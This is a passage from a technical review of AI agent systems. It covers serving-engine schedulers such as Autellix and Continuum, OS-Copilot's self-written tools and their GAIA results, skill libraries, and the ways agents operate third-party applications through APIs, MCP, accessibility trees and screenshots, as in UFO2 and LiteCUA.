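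Luo and colleagues give an example with two long programs and two short ones on an engine that can run two calls at once. The total waiting time is 18 units under both first come, first served and a multilevel feedback queue, a classic method that starts every new call at top priority and lowers its priority as it runs. The feedback queue starts the short programs sooner, but it also gives top priority to each new call from a long program. Autellix's rule reduces the total to 12 units.

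The full tests used models of 8, 70 and 180 billion parameters. Luo and colleagues compared Autellix with plain vLLM, a tuned version of vLLM, and the tuned version with a feedback queue added. The table gives the largest gain in throughput at equal latency.

| Workload | Over plain vLLM | Over tuned vLLM | Over the feedback queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat and tool use | 8 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
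| Tree search, about 160 calls per program | 5 times | 2 times | 2.5 times |
| All of these mixed | 15 times | 4 times | 5.5 times |

In their summary, Luo and colleagues report a gain of 4 to 15 times over plain vLLM. Much of that gain comes from prefix caching, which the tuned version of vLLM also has. An agent's prompt repeats nearly everything in its previous one, and prefix caching keeps the earlier results so that the engine does not have to process the repeated part again. Better scheduling produced a gain of at most two to four times over the tuned version.

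The nearest comparison for AIOS's total times is a test of Autellix in which all the programs arrived at the start. Autellix finished them 10 to 40% sooner than the other systems. AIOS's reduction of 51% is larger, but the systems compared with Autellix all had queues and batching. With 4,000 programs, the feedback queue ran out of memory and never finished, even though it could move caches into more than 1.2 terabytes of space off the card. It had started so many calls that the system was kept busy moving caches back and forth, an overhead that AIOS's round-robin also has on a smaller scale.

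Autellix barely covers what happens while an agent waits for a tool. An engine treats a model call as finished after its last token and gives its cache space to other calls in the queue. If the call requested a tool, the agent may send the same long prompt again a second later. In *Continuum*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded 100 runs of a coding agent, which made about 11 model calls per task. Its tools took 0.9 seconds on average, but the times varied widely. For "cd", the command that changes folder, the slowest tenth of the calls accounted for 94% of the total delay.

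*Astraea* (2025) describes two ways to free space on the card during a tool call: discarding the cache and recomputing it afterwards, or moving it to the computer's main memory and bringing it back. *Idleness is Relative* (2026) also uses main memory as a second place to store idle caches. Li and colleagues object that moving the cache solves only part of the problem, because after every tool call the agent still has to wait for other calls to free space on the card, however fast the cache can return.

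Their scheduler, Continuum, instead keeps the cache on the card for a limited time, τ, and picks the τ that gives the highest value of

P(τ) × (ηT + R) − τ

P(τ) is the share of this tool's past calls that finished within τ seconds. R is the time needed to reload or recompute the cache, and T is the average time that returning agents spend in the queue. η is usually between 0 and 1, and is higher when having made more calls reliably means that a program has fewer left. The final τ is subtracted because holding the cache keeps other calls off that part of the card. Suppose that losing the cache would add 3 seconds of delay in all (ηT + R = 3), and that 80% of a tool's calls finish within half a second, 90% within 2 seconds and all within 30. Waiting half a second scores 0.8 × 3 − 0.5 = 1.9, waiting 2 seconds scores 0.7, and waiting 30 seconds scores −27. Continuum would therefore hold the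 cache for half a second and then release it.

In tests with replayed coding and web-search tasks, Continuum cut delays by a factor of 1.12 to 3.66 compared with existing systems. On the servers of an unnamed start-up, the factor reached 8.18. Li and colleagues also tested their own implementation of Autellix's rule, which did better than the standard engines on web search but worse on coding. The coding agent's number of calls varied little between tasks, with a standard deviation of about 2, so an agent that had made ten calls was usually close to finishing, but Autellix's rule gave it low priority. Continuum serves the programs that arrived first, which suits tasks of predictable length. Autellix's rule suits less predictable workloads, such as the chat conversations in its own tests, which averaged about 7 calls but ran to as many as 80.

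Better use of the graphics card eventually moves the bottleneck elsewhere. *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (2025) reports that with batches of 128 requests, a web-search agent and a coding agent both gave the computer's ordinary processor more work than it could handle. A scheduler inside a serving engine can't control that work because it handles only calls to the model. AIOS also queues tool calls and could hold some back, but Mei and colleagues' throughput figure counts completed system calls of every kind, so it can't show whether the tool queue helps.

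## OS-Copilot: an agent that writes and keeps its own tools

AIOS shares a model among many agents, but developers still have to supply the agents' tools. An agent that works across a whole computer may need tools for hundreds of applications, and Wu and colleagues considered it impractical for people to write tools and prompts for each one. In OS-Copilot, the model writes a tool when it needs one. Their agent, FRIDAY, also stores the more general tools and reuses them in later tasks, which is why they call it "self-improving".

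### Plans, memories and actions

OS-Copilot has a planner, a configurator and an actor. The planner's prompt contains the user's request, the system version, the available tools and the contents of the current folder. The model replies with a list of subtasks and, for each one, the names of any subtasks that have to finish first. The subtasks and their dependencies form a directed acyclic graph, which means that no chain of dependencies leads back to the subtask where it began. Subtasks in such a loop could never start, because each would need another to finish first.

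Suppose a user wants a chart of the past ten years' sales, adjusted for inflation. The agent can read the sales file and look up the inflation rates at the same time, because neither depends on the other, but it can't draw the chart until it has both. Each subtask in a parallel plan like this gets a sub-agent with its own configurator and actor. Wu and colleagues don't report how much time running subtasks in parallel saves.

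The planner also gives each subtask a type. "API" subtasks get information from the internet through services on a fixed list, "Code" subtasks work with files or the operating system, and "QA" subtasks derive an answer from earlier results. In the example, looking up inflation is an API subtask and drawing the chart is a Code subtask.

The configurator collects what the actor needs for a subtask. Wu and colleagues modelled it on human memory and named its parts after terms from psychology. Declarative memory holds facts, such as the version of the operating system, and records of past tasks. It was also meant to hold the user's preferences, but this remained a concept because there was no benchmark to test it. Procedural memory holds the tools. It starts with four human-written ones, which search with Bing, load web pages, turn speech into text and answer questions about images. Working memory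 retrieves the relevant items from the other two, puts them into the actor's prompt, and saves any changes afterwards.

The actor writes an action and runs it, and a module called the critic then judges whether the subtask is complete.

### Switching a Mac to dark mode

Wu and colleagues show how FRIDAY handles the subtask "Change the system into the Dark mode" on a Mac. The configurator first searches the stored tools for one whose description is close in meaning to the subtask, as a vector database does. No tool is similar enough, so FRIDAY prompts the model to write one. The new tool is Python code that uses AppleScript, Apple's language for controlling macOS and its applications.

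FRIDAY is prompted to write tools that will also work for other tasks of the same kind. Anything specific to the current task should be a parameter, a value that the caller supplies. For instance, one of its Excel tools deletes whichever sheet the caller names. If the name "March" were written into the code, the tool could delete only sheets with that name.

FRIDAY saves the code in a file, and the model writes the line that calls it. If the model lacks a value the call needs, such as a file path, it may make one up, but under the prompt's instructions, it should list any invented value as fake. FRIDAY then runs the file in the terminal.

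The critic is another prompt to the model, containing the subtask, the code, the output, any error messages and a list of the files in the working folder. The model replies with its reasoning, a true or false verdict on whether the subtask is complete, and a score out of 10. If the verdict is false, a module called the refiner prompts the model to correct the tool, the call or the subtask, and FRIDAY tries again, up to three attempts. A tool that scores above 8 goes into procedural memory, so the next time a user asks for dark mode, FRIDAY can reuse the tool instead of writing it again.

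### The model as judge of its own work

In the dark-mode example, the critic has very little evidence. Its prompt doesn't include a screenshot, and a script that changes a Mac's appearance normally prints nothing and leaves the working folder unchanged. Unless the code reads the setting back, the critic can only check that the code looks right and that there was no error message, so it can't tell a success from a silent failure. The refiner's prompt also makes error messages less useful, because it asks for code that catches its own errors. If the rewritten code catches an error and prints nothing, the critic has no sign that anything went wrong.

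Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether a subtask has succeeded. Unlike a benchmark question, a subtask that the planner has just made up has no known answer, so checking it requires comparing the state of the computer before and after. Handwritten rules can't cover every possible subtask, and a model's judgement may be wrong.

The critic's score instead measures how general the code is. Under the prompt's scale, code with one task's details built in should get 1 to 4. Code that handles other tasks of the same kind, but has weak error handling, comments, efficiency or security, should get 5 to 7, and better code should get 8 or more. The model scores the code by reading it, since FRIDAY has run the tool on only one subtask. FRIDAY may well keep a new sorting tool that handles numbers correctly but puts dates in the wrong order, if the first subtask involves only numbers.

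*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), which is about agents that act in the physical world, describes a stricter test. In its example, an agent repairs a robot's program for handling a moka pot, and the repair has to work in the trials used for debugging and then in trials the agent has not seen. The test matters because an agent "keeps whatever its acceptance test lets through". Suppose FRIDAY writes 100 tools, 70 of which work, and keeps 66 of the working tools and 10 of the faulty ones. About one in eight of its stored tools is then faulty, and FRIDAY will repeat each fault every time it uses the tool, until the critic notices.

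### Practising with spreadsheets

FRIDAY can also build tools before a user needs them, which Wu and colleagues call self-directed learning. Given a goal such as mastering spreadsheets, the model proposes practice tasks that run from easy to hard. FRIDAY attempts them in the usual way and keeps the tools that score well enough. Voyager, an earlier agent, learned to play Minecraft by a similar method.

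Wu and colleagues tested this on 20 spreadsheet tasks from the dataset behind SheetCopilot, an agent designed for spreadsheets. FRIDAY first set itself 10 practice tasks and stored eight tools, including ones for sorting a sheet, formatting a column and inserting a line chart.

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| SheetCopilot | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8 |
| SheetCopilot | Claude | 9 |
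| SheetCopilot | GPT-4 | 11 |
| FRIDAY without practice | GPT-4 | 0 |
| FRIDAY after practice | GPT-4 | 12 |

FRIDAY scored 60% and SheetCopilot 55%, a difference of one task, which is too small to show which is better. Matching SheetCopilot is still impressive, because FRIDAY's model wrote its own tools, while people wrote and checked SheetCopilot's by hand.

The rise from 0 to 12 is too large to be luck, but it may not be entirely due to the stored tools. Without practice, FRIDAY tended to use pandas and matplotlib, general Python libraries for analysing data and drawing charts, and it failed every task. The practice tasks were about using openpyxl, a library made for Excel files. If the researchers named that library in the learning goal, as their description suggests, FRIDAY began its practice with a hint that the unpractised version never had. They could have separated the two effects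 by testing a third version with no stored tools but an instruction to use openpyxl.

FRIDAY's tools use openpyxl to edit the workbook file directly, without Excel being open or even installed, so FRIDAY didn't learn to operate Excel itself. Relying on openpyxl limits what the tools can do. It can't create a real pivot table (a summary that Excel can rearrange and update), so FRIDAY's tool, according to its description, makes a "simulated pivot table" instead.

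In a PowerPoint demonstration, Wu and colleagues asked FRIDAY to make one slide with an exact title colour, font sizes, line spacing and picture size. FRIDAY got the fonts and the picture wrong before practice and completed the slide afterwards. By then it had stored seven tools, five of which did things the slide required, such as changing the line spacing and resizing a picture. Because the demonstration used only one slide and the practice was so similar to the test, it shows that the method can work but not how often.

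### What GAIA measured

Wu and colleagues ran their main test on GAIA, a set of 466 questions from Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023). The questions are simple in concept but tedious to answer. One of the easiest, from level 1, asks how many patients enrolled in a particular acne trial, according to a US government website. A level 3 question starts with a NASA photograph of two astronauts. The agent has to identify one of them, find the other members of that astronaut's training group, and work out which of them spent the least time in space. People answered 92% of the questions correctly.

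Each GAIA question has one short answer, and only that answer is scored. An agent has to search, read files and calculate, but it never has to change a setting, send a message or edit a document for the user. GAIA therefore tests FRIDAY as a research assistant, and a GAIA score is weak evidence of how well FRIDAY operates a computer.

Mialon and colleagues published some of the answers and kept the rest secret for testing. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) lists 53, 86 and 26 public questions at the three levels, which leaves 93, 159 and 49 for the test. Apart from the scores for GPT-4 with plugins, all the percentages in Wu and colleagues' results correspond to whole numbers of these test questions.

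| System | Level 1, out of 93 | Level 2, out of 159 | Level 3, out of 49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 9 | 11 | 0 |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4 with plugins | (30.3%) | (9.7%) | 0 |
| FRIDAY without learning | 34 (36.56%) | 28 (17.61%) | 3 (6.12%) |
| FRIDAY | 38 (40.86%) | 32 (20.13%) | 3 (6.12%) |

Wu and colleagues say that FRIDAY outperformed previous methods by 35%. This is a relative gain over GPT-4 with plugins at level 1, from 30.3% to 40.86%, or about 10.6 percentage points. The 30.3% comes from Mialon and colleagues, who typed the questions into ChatGPT by hand. For each question, they guessed which abilities it required and chose either ChatGPT's data-analysis mode or up to three plugins (add-ons from other companies). They call the result an "oracle" estimate of what GPT-4 might achieve if it always had suitable tools, and warn that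 it is hard to reproduce because plugins kept changing or disappearing.

The hand-picking should have helped GPT-4, so it doesn't exaggerate FRIDAY's lead. But GPT-4's 30.3% must come from a different set of questions than the 93 FRIDAY answered, because 28 correct answers out of 93 would be 30.1% and 29 would be 31.2%. FRIDAY also ran on the newer GPT-4 Turbo. The 35% lead is therefore best read as a rough comparison with the strongest earlier score. AutoGPT, which chose its own tools as FRIDAY does, answered 14 of the 93 questions correctly, while FRIDAY answered 38.

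With learning, FRIDAY answered eight more of the 301 questions correctly, four at level 1, four at level 2 and none at level 3. Whether that could be chance depends on how many questions only one of the two versions got right, which Wu and colleagues don't report. If there were only eight such questions, and the version with learning got them all right, chance would be an unlikely explanation. If there were 40 and it got 24 right, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a quarter of the time.

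FRIDAY practised for GAIA on the benchmark's public questions, rather than on tasks it set itself, and stored nine tools. Four of these read common types of file and one creates a folder. GPT-4 Turbo could write any of these five again in a few lines whenever it needed them. Another tool calculates the check digit of a ten-digit ISBN, the number that identifies a book, which few questions are likely to require. The stored tools reduced FRIDAY's average time on a level 1 question only slightly, from 124 seconds to 118.

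Most of FRIDAY's advantage came from parts of the system other than learning. GPT-4 Turbo on its own answered 20 of the 301 questions, FRIDAY without learning answered 65, and FRIDAY with learning answered 73. Wu and colleagues credit the planner, critic and refiner, partly because AutoGPT also splits up tasks and has memory and tools, yet did much worse. But AutoGPT differs from FRIDAY in many ways, and they did not test FRIDAY with each part removed in turn. Some of the 45 answers that FRIDAY without learning added over GPT-4 Turbo may have come from the search engine and the other three basic tools.

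GAIA scores have since risen to the human level. The best test result on the official *GAIA Leaderboard* came in June 2026 from a system that combines several models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRIDAY, February 2024 | 40.9% | 20.1% | 6.1% |
| Best leaderboard entry, June 2026 | 97.9% | 91.8% | 87.8% |
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% |

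The entry is labelled version 22. A developer who submits many versions can tune a system to the test without seeing the answers, so the same system might do somewhat worse on new questions. More ordinary agents scored lower in the independent runs that *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes. The best, running on Claude Opus 4, answered 64.8% of the 165 public questions, for about four dollars each. The answers to the public questions are on the web, where an agent with a search engine could find them, and GAIA's maintainers have closed their leaderboard for those questions because it was "no longer informative". The *Gaia2 Leaderboard* describes a successor, Gaia2, which adds ambiguous instructions, deadlines and surroundings that change while the agent works.

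### What improves, and how often agents reuse it

Practice changes FRIDAY's memory, mainly a collection of Python files, but leaves its model unchanged. Deleting the files removes the skills, and copying them to another computer gives a new FRIDAY the same skills without practice. A person can also read a faulty tool and correct it, which would be much harder if the fault were in the model's weights. "Self-improving" is a fair description of the whole system, but only in the sense that it builds up a better set of saved tools.

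Saving tools helps only if the agent reuses them, and Wu and colleagues don't report how often FRIDAY did. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, counted reuse in two systems that store tools for mathematics, both of which had been reported to improve accuracy. One of them, LEGO-Prover, writes proofs for a proof checker and saves lemmas, which are small proved results, for later problems. It saved more than 20,000 lemmas, and about 6% of them appeared in the prompts that led to its final proofs. Only one lemma appeared word for word in more than one proof, and it appeared in two.

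TroVE, the other system, writes Python programs to solve word problems. Across 3,201 test questions it kept 15 functions, and its correct solutions reused two of them a total of three times. When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues ran TroVE without its library but with the same number of attempts at each question, it did better on three of the four subjects they tried. They suggest that LEGO-Prover's gains came mainly from retrying failed steps, and TroVE's from generating 15 solutions and taking the most common answer.

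Stored tools can fail in this way because they are too narrow. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025), which also examines LEGO-Prover, concludes that the system's lemmas were too specific to help with other problems. Another possible reason is that the problems are too different from one another. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that the questions in TroVE's test shared too little beyond operations that standard Python libraries already provide. The same explanation would fit FRIDAY's results. GAIA's questions cover many subjects, and learning added eight correct answers out of 301. The spreadsheet tasks repeated the same few operations, and learning added 12 completed tasks out of 20, though the openpyxl hint may account for part of that gain.

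Practice also uses model calls that the version of FRIDAY without learning did not get. *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (2025) finds that a model can sometimes match or beat a system with a toolbox if it uses the same amount of computing on extra attempts. A fair comparison would give the version of FRIDAY without learning more attempts at each test question, up to the amount of computing the practice required, and take its most common answer.

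### Skills in later agents

Since 2025 many agents have stored knowledge as "skills", a format that Anthropic introduced. A skill is a folder with plain-language instructions and sometimes scripts and reference files. The agent's prompt lists only the skills' names and descriptions, and the model chooses which to open. FRIDAY's tools serve the same purpose, but they are code, and the configurator chooses among them by comparing descriptions.

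In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether skills help agents. They gave agents 87 tasks, such as analysing scientific data or detecting intrusions in a network, and marked the results with automatic tests instead of a model's judgement. With expert-written skills, the average pass rate across 18 combinations of model and agent software rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. They rejected any skill that included file names, numbers or commands specific to a task, to prevent skills from simply containing the answer.

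For three of the combinations, they also had the agent write its own skills before starting on the task.

| Agent and model | Experts' skills, compared with none | Agent's own skills, compared with none |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | +18.2 points | −8.1 points |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | +19.7 points | −11.3 points |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | +24.8 points | −11.5 points |

The agents did worse with their own skills than with none at all. Li, Liu and colleagues found several reasons in the records of the runs: sometimes the agent never opened the skills it had written, writing them took effort away from the task, and some contained confidently stated mistakes. These agents wrote their skills without testing them, whereas FRIDAY has to run a tool successfully, or at least appear to, before storing it. The result shows that writing down advice doesn't in itself improve performance,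 but it doesn't show that FRIDAY's tools are harmful.

Finding the right skill is another difficulty. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports that performance dropped substantially as researchers went from telling agents which skills to load, to letting them choose, to mixing in irrelevant skills from a collection of 34,000. FRIDAY chose from 13 tools in its GAIA test. An agent that kept practising for a year might have thousands, many with similar descriptions, and its searches would return the wrong one more often.

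Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, got much better results from skills that a model writes. In their method, an agent attempts the tasks, and a second agent, running on the same model, reads the record to find out what went wrong. It revises the skill and tests the revision on the tasks. A separate reviewer, which has no access to the second agent's reasoning, rejects revisions that change nothing of substance or that the first agent never opened. The score comes from an automatic test of each task, which neither agent can alter. The second agent's instructions are also a skill, and it revises them by the same procedure. On 83 tasks from SkillsBench, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna as the model, the pass rates were:

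| Skills available to the agent | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Written by the agent before starting | 42.9% |
| Written by people | 56.4% |
| Skill∞, with fixed instructions for revising | 55.9% |
| Skill∞, with instructions that it had revised | 60.7% |

Skill∞ beat the human-written skills overall but did worse in cybersecurity, natural science and finance. Each skill took an average of 8.7 million input tokens to produce, so the method makes sense only for tasks that come up often.

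Like FRIDAY, Skill∞ leaves the model itself unchanged, so the gains are limited to what a folder of instructions and scripts can hold. The important difference is that Skill∞ uses an automatic test, so, as Tao and colleagues point out, the method applies only where software can reliably score the result. A test can count the sheets in a workbook, but it can't easily establish whether an agent has tidied a folder the way its owner wanted. For tasks like that, an agent still depends on a model's judgement, as FRIDAY did.

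*From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (2026) comes closest to repeating the FRIDAY experiment. It compares a computer-using agent that builds up a skill library with the same agent, on the same tasks, when its library stays empty. The library helped, but how much depended on the kind of task, and revising a skill repeatedly did not always improve it.

### Software that code cannot reach

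FRIDAY's tools work through code, which Wu and colleagues regard as one of its main limits. Much commercial software is closed-source, and many programs cannot be controlled from code. But almost every application has windows, buttons and menus, which work much the same way across programs. OS-Copilot could already send clicks and keystrokes, but its model could not look at a screenshot and work out where to click. FRIDAY's web tools likewise could read a page but not press a button on it, and Wu and colleagues list web browsing among the agent's weak points.

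The OS-Copilot paper also warns that FRIDAY depends on its prompts. Its planner, tool generator, executor, critic and refiner are all long instructions tuned to particular models, so the agent's performance could change dramatically with a different model. The alternative is to train a model to operate computers, but that needs many recorded examples of tasks, which were hard to collect at the time.

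The group's later work addressed both problems. OS-Atlas, from October 2024, is a model trained to find buttons and other elements in screenshots. OS-Genesis, released that December, produces training examples by reversing the order that FRIDAY used in practice. An agent first explores an application by clicking, and a model then works out what tasks those clicks would accomplish. The group trains a new model on these examples instead of saving tools in a folder.

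By January 2026 the group had built *OS-Symphony* (2026), a framework in which an agent completed 63.5% of the tasks in WindowsAgentArena, a benchmark of work in Windows applications, using GPT-5, and 62.2% using the smaller and cheaper GPT-5 Mini. This agent can use an application through its windows and buttons, as a person would, whereas FRIDAY's Excel tools edit files.

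## How agents reach third-party applications

FRIDAY could edit spreadsheets with its own tools because Excel saves workbooks in a format that other programs can read and write. An agent has much less to work with in many other applications. Suppose, for example, that a user asks an agent to change a chart title in an Excel workbook from "Sales 2024" to "Sales 2025" and then send the workbook to a colleague through a closed-source messaging application. The agent has five possible channels.

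| Channel | What the agent receives | Correcting the title | Sending the file | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell commands and scripts | Files and command output | Possible | Usually impossible | Nobody, if the file format is public |
| The application's API | Data from inside the application | One call | Only if the API has a function for it | The application's maker |
| Tools declared through MCP or a system registry | Descriptions of tools, and their results | One call, if the tool exists | One call, if the tool exists | The maker, or a developer with an API to build on |
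| Accessibility tree | Names, types and positions of on-screen elements | Depends on how Excel describes the chart | Possible if the buttons have labels | The maker, by describing the interface properly |
| Screenshots, mouse and keyboard | An image of the screen | Possible | Possible | Nobody, unless the maker blocks agents |

### One task through five channels

An Excel workbook is a zip archive of structured text files, and each chart has its own file inside. A script can unpack the archive, replace a chart's title and repack the archive without starting Excel. But the script can go wrong without an error message. If the title comes from a cell, the chart's file contains only a copy of the cell's text, and Excel will restore the old title when it next updates the chart. A library such as openpyxl, which FRIDAY used, doesn't support everything an Excel file can contain, so saving a workbook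 with it may remove some shapes.

The shell is of little use for sending the file. A closed-source messaging application usually has no command for sending files, and it exchanges encrypted data with its maker's servers in an undocumented format. A script can start the application, but it can't access the user's contacts or press the "Send" button.

An application's API gives an agent access to the running program. On Windows, Excel accepts calls through COM, a system that lets one program control another. One line of code can set a chart title in an open workbook, and another can read it back to check the change. APIs are precise, but someone has to write integration code for each application, as Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *UFO2*. The application's maker also decides which functions the API includes. WhatsApp, for example, offers businesses an API for sending messages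 but has none for controlling a personal account.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, gives these functions a common format. The agent's software gets its list of tools from an MCP server, a program that describes each tool in plain language and specifies its inputs. The model might then call a tool named "set_chart_title", giving the workbook, the chart and the new text. The MCP server turns this into the COM call and returns the result.

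Connecting 10 agents to 20 applications one pair at a time takes 200 pieces of software. With MCP's common format, each agent and each application needs only one, or 30 in all. But an MCP server can only do what the application already allows. If the messaging application has no function for sending a file, the server can send one only by clicking the application's buttons. Long lists of tools also take up space in the context window and lead to the same wrong choices as large collections of skills.

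The accessibility tree is a by-product of software for blind users. Operating systems collect information from applications so that a screen reader can report that a certain rectangle is a button, that its name is "Send", and whether it is available. The Windows version is UI Automation. An agent can search the tree for "Send" and press the button through the same interface, often without moving the mouse. This works even if the button has moved since the last update, but it fails when the application draws its own buttons without describing them, or describes a whole chart as one object without a separate title.

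With screenshots, an agent can use any application that a person can see and operate. To correct the title, it clicks on the chart, selects the old text, types the new text and saves the workbook. It then opens the messaging application, finds the colleague, attaches the file and clicks "Send". The job takes about a dozen actions instead of two calls, and each action may need a new screenshot and another run of the model. A notification can cover the button the agent is about to click. If two contacts have the same name, the agent has to tell them apart by their pictures, whereas an API would give each a unique number.

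### From "the Save button" to a position on the screen

To click on something, an agent needs its screen coordinates. Visual grounding is the step that turns a description such as "the Save button" into those coordinates. It is separate from deciding what to do, so a model can correctly decide to save the workbook and then click on "Print" by mistake.

If the accessibility tree lists a button, the agent doesn't need vision to find it. The tree might give the button's position as a rectangle from 800 to 848 pixels across and 600 to 640 pixels down, and the software clicks in the centre, at (824, 620). Without the tree, a separate vision model can draw a rectangle around anything that resembles a button or a text box. One common method, Set-of-Mark, then prints a number on every rectangle. The language model only has to answer with a number, such as 17, and ordinary code looks up that rectangle's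 position.

Other models, such as OS-Atlas from the group behind OS-Copilot, produce the coordinates themselves. OS-Atlas's training examples pair descriptions of elements with their positions in screenshots. Small errors matter because software often shrinks a screenshot before giving it to the model. If a screen is 3,840 pixels wide and the model receives an image 1,280 pixels wide, the software has to multiply the model's answer by three, so (275, 207) becomes (825, 621). An error of 5 pixels in the small image becomes 15 on the screen. A click aimed at the centre of an icon 24 pixels wide would then miss, because the icon extends only 12 pixels on each side of its centre.

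A position that was correct in the screenshot can be out of date by the time the agent clicks. If a banner pushes the page down in between, the agent clicks on whatever has taken the button's place. An agent with access to the tree can check that the button is still there just before it clicks.

### UFO2: an API first, clicks if necessary

Microsoft's UFO2, from April 2025, combines nearly all of these channels. It works for one user and operates that user's applications, so it is a computer-using agent with unusually close links to Windows, although Zhang and colleagues call it an "AgentOS".

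A coordinating agent, the HostAgent, splits the request into subtasks, opens the necessary applications and starts an AppAgent for each one. In the example, the Excel AppAgent would correct the title and put the file's location on a shared "blackboard", where the messaging application's AppAgent could read it.

Each AppAgent in UFO2 prefers to call an API function when a suitable one exists, and uses clicks and keystrokes when the function is missing or fails. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, exporting a workbook to a simpler format took five steps through the menus but one API call. They wrote a dozen functions for Word, Excel and PowerPoint by hand. None of the functions they list changes a chart title, so the version of UFO2 they tested would have had to click on the title to change it, though it could have saved the workbook with a call.

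UFO2 finds buttons by reading the accessibility tree and keeping the elements that are visible and enabled. A vision model, OmniParser-v2, then searches the screenshot for anything the tree missed. Both lists often contain the same button, so UFO2 divides the area shared by the two rectangles by the total area they cover. If the result is above 10%, it discards the rectangle found by the vision model. For example, two rectangles of 40 by 40 pixels, one of them 10 pixels to the right of the other, share 1,200 square pixels out of 2,000, or 60%, so UFO2 treats them as one button. An icon of the same size that is missing from the tree, on a toolbar of 800 by 40 pixels, overlaps the toolbar's rectangle by only 5%, so UFO2 keeps it.

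The tree also saves time by letting UFO2 request several actions from each run of the model, which Zhang and colleagues found took about 10 seconds. Before each action, UFO2 checks with Windows that the target is still visible and enabled. In one example, the model planned clicks on "Paste", "Quick Style" and "Grid Filled", but "Grid Filled" was gone after the second click, so UFO2 stopped and requested a new plan from the model. On tasks that GPT-4o completed both with and without this method, the method reduced the average number of steps from 13.3 to 7.4 in one benchmark and from 10.0 to 8.8 in another. The check can't detect every mistake. For example, it would still allow a click on "Save" after an earlier click had opened the wrong document, because the button would be visible and enabled.

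Agents that control the real mouse keep the user from working while they run. UFO2 therefore runs in a second desktop session, which appears in a window on the user's screen and has its own mouse and keyboard input. Applications in this session still run with the user's identity and passwords, so the agent has as much authority as it would on the main desktop.

Zhang and colleagues tested UFO2 on WindowsAgentArena, which has 154 tasks, and on OSWorld-W, the 49 Windows tasks from a larger benchmark. They compared it with several agents, including OpenAI's Operator, which worked from screenshots. The basic version of UFO2 used only the accessibility tree and clicks.

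| Agent | WindowsAgentArena | OSWorld-W |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | 20.8% | 14.3% |
| UFO2, basic version, GPT-4o | 23.4% | 16.3% |
| UFO2, full version, GPT-4o | 27.9% | 28.6% |
| UFO2, full version, o1 | 30.5% | 32.7% |

These scores are now out of date, since the agent in *OS-Symphony* later scored more than twice as high on WindowsAgentArena. The comparisons within UFO2 are more useful because they show what each channel added when the model stayed the same.

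The API functions raised the score on OSWorld-W from 16.3% to 22.4% with GPT-4o and to 24.5% with o1, a gain of three or four tasks out of 49. The sample is small, and its tasks suited the functions, since 27 of them involved office software. The reduction in steps is more convincing. On the tasks that o1 completed both with and without the functions, the average fell from 16.0 steps to 6.6.

Channels don't explain all of the full version's lead over Operator. Zhang and colleagues also wrote 34 help documents "tailored to benchmark tasks", with step-by-step instructions that UFO2 could look up during the test. A company might well write such instructions for its own staff, but they make the test easier for an agent that has them. The basic version, which had no help documents or API functions, beat Operator by only four tasks in WindowsAgentArena and one in OSWorld-W.

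The quality of an application's accessibility data made a large difference. More than 62% of the basic version's failures in WindowsAgentArena happened because it couldn't find a button or other element it needed. The office tasks there use LibreOffice, which Zhang and colleagues say follows accessibility standards poorly, and the basic version completed 2.3% of them with GPT-4o. On OSWorld-W, where most of the office tasks use Microsoft's own applications, it completed 22.2%. The two benchmarks also set different tasks, so the accessibility data may not explain the whole gap.

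The accessibility tree was still useful alongside vision. With GPT-4o, finding elements by vision alone worked better than using the tree on WindowsAgentArena (26.6% against 23.4%) but worse on OSWorld-W (14.3% against 22.4%). With o1, vision alone was worse on both. Combining the two methods matched or beat the better one for both models on both benchmarks.

### LiteCUA: a computer as an MCP server

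LiteCUA, from May 2025, describes one small set of tools for a whole computer, nearly the opposite of UFO2's approach of adding special functions for individual applications. Its developers, from the group behind AIOS, added an MCP server to the AIOS tool manager, along with software that controls a virtual machine. This is a simulated computer in which an agent's mistakes can't damage the real one. An AIOS agent can then use the computer through MCP, as it would a search engine or a calendar.

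The agent's Perceptor combines a screenshot with the accessibility tree and produces descriptions such as "Type: Button, Usage: Open the chrome". Its Reasoner chooses the next action, and its Actor converts that action into a command, such as a click at position (100, 100). The available actions include clicking, typing, scrolling and dragging.

This MCP server therefore has no "set_chart_title" tool. The agent has to click on the chart title and type, just as it would without MCP, and it fails for the same reasons. It is hard to know what an agent can do with an application or a computer that "supports MCP" without reading the list of tools.

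On OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks, LiteCUA scored 14.66% with GPT-4o. GPT-4o without the added software scored 11.21%, and FRIDAY scored 11.11%. AgentStore, the best of the other agents in the comparison, scored 13.55%, so LiteCUA's lead over it is about four tasks. LiteCUA's developers credit the way the system presents the computer to the model. But LiteCUA also divides its work among several modules, and they didn't test those modules without the MCP server, so the gain may come from either the presentation or the division of work.

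LiteCUA completed 13 of 24 operating-system tasks, but none of the 47 tasks in LibreOffice's spreadsheet program and none of the 15 in the email program Thunderbird. It used up its limit of 50 steps on every spreadsheet and email task. The example of correcting a chart and sending the file combines spreadsheet and email work, the two kinds LiteCUA was worst at.

### Lists of actions in the operating system

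UFO2 needed its own custom-written Excel functions because Windows had no general list of what applications could do for an agent. Microsoft, Apple and Google have each added one. Developers declare certain actions in their applications, the operating system keeps the list, and an assistant or agent can search it and run an action without using the application's windows.

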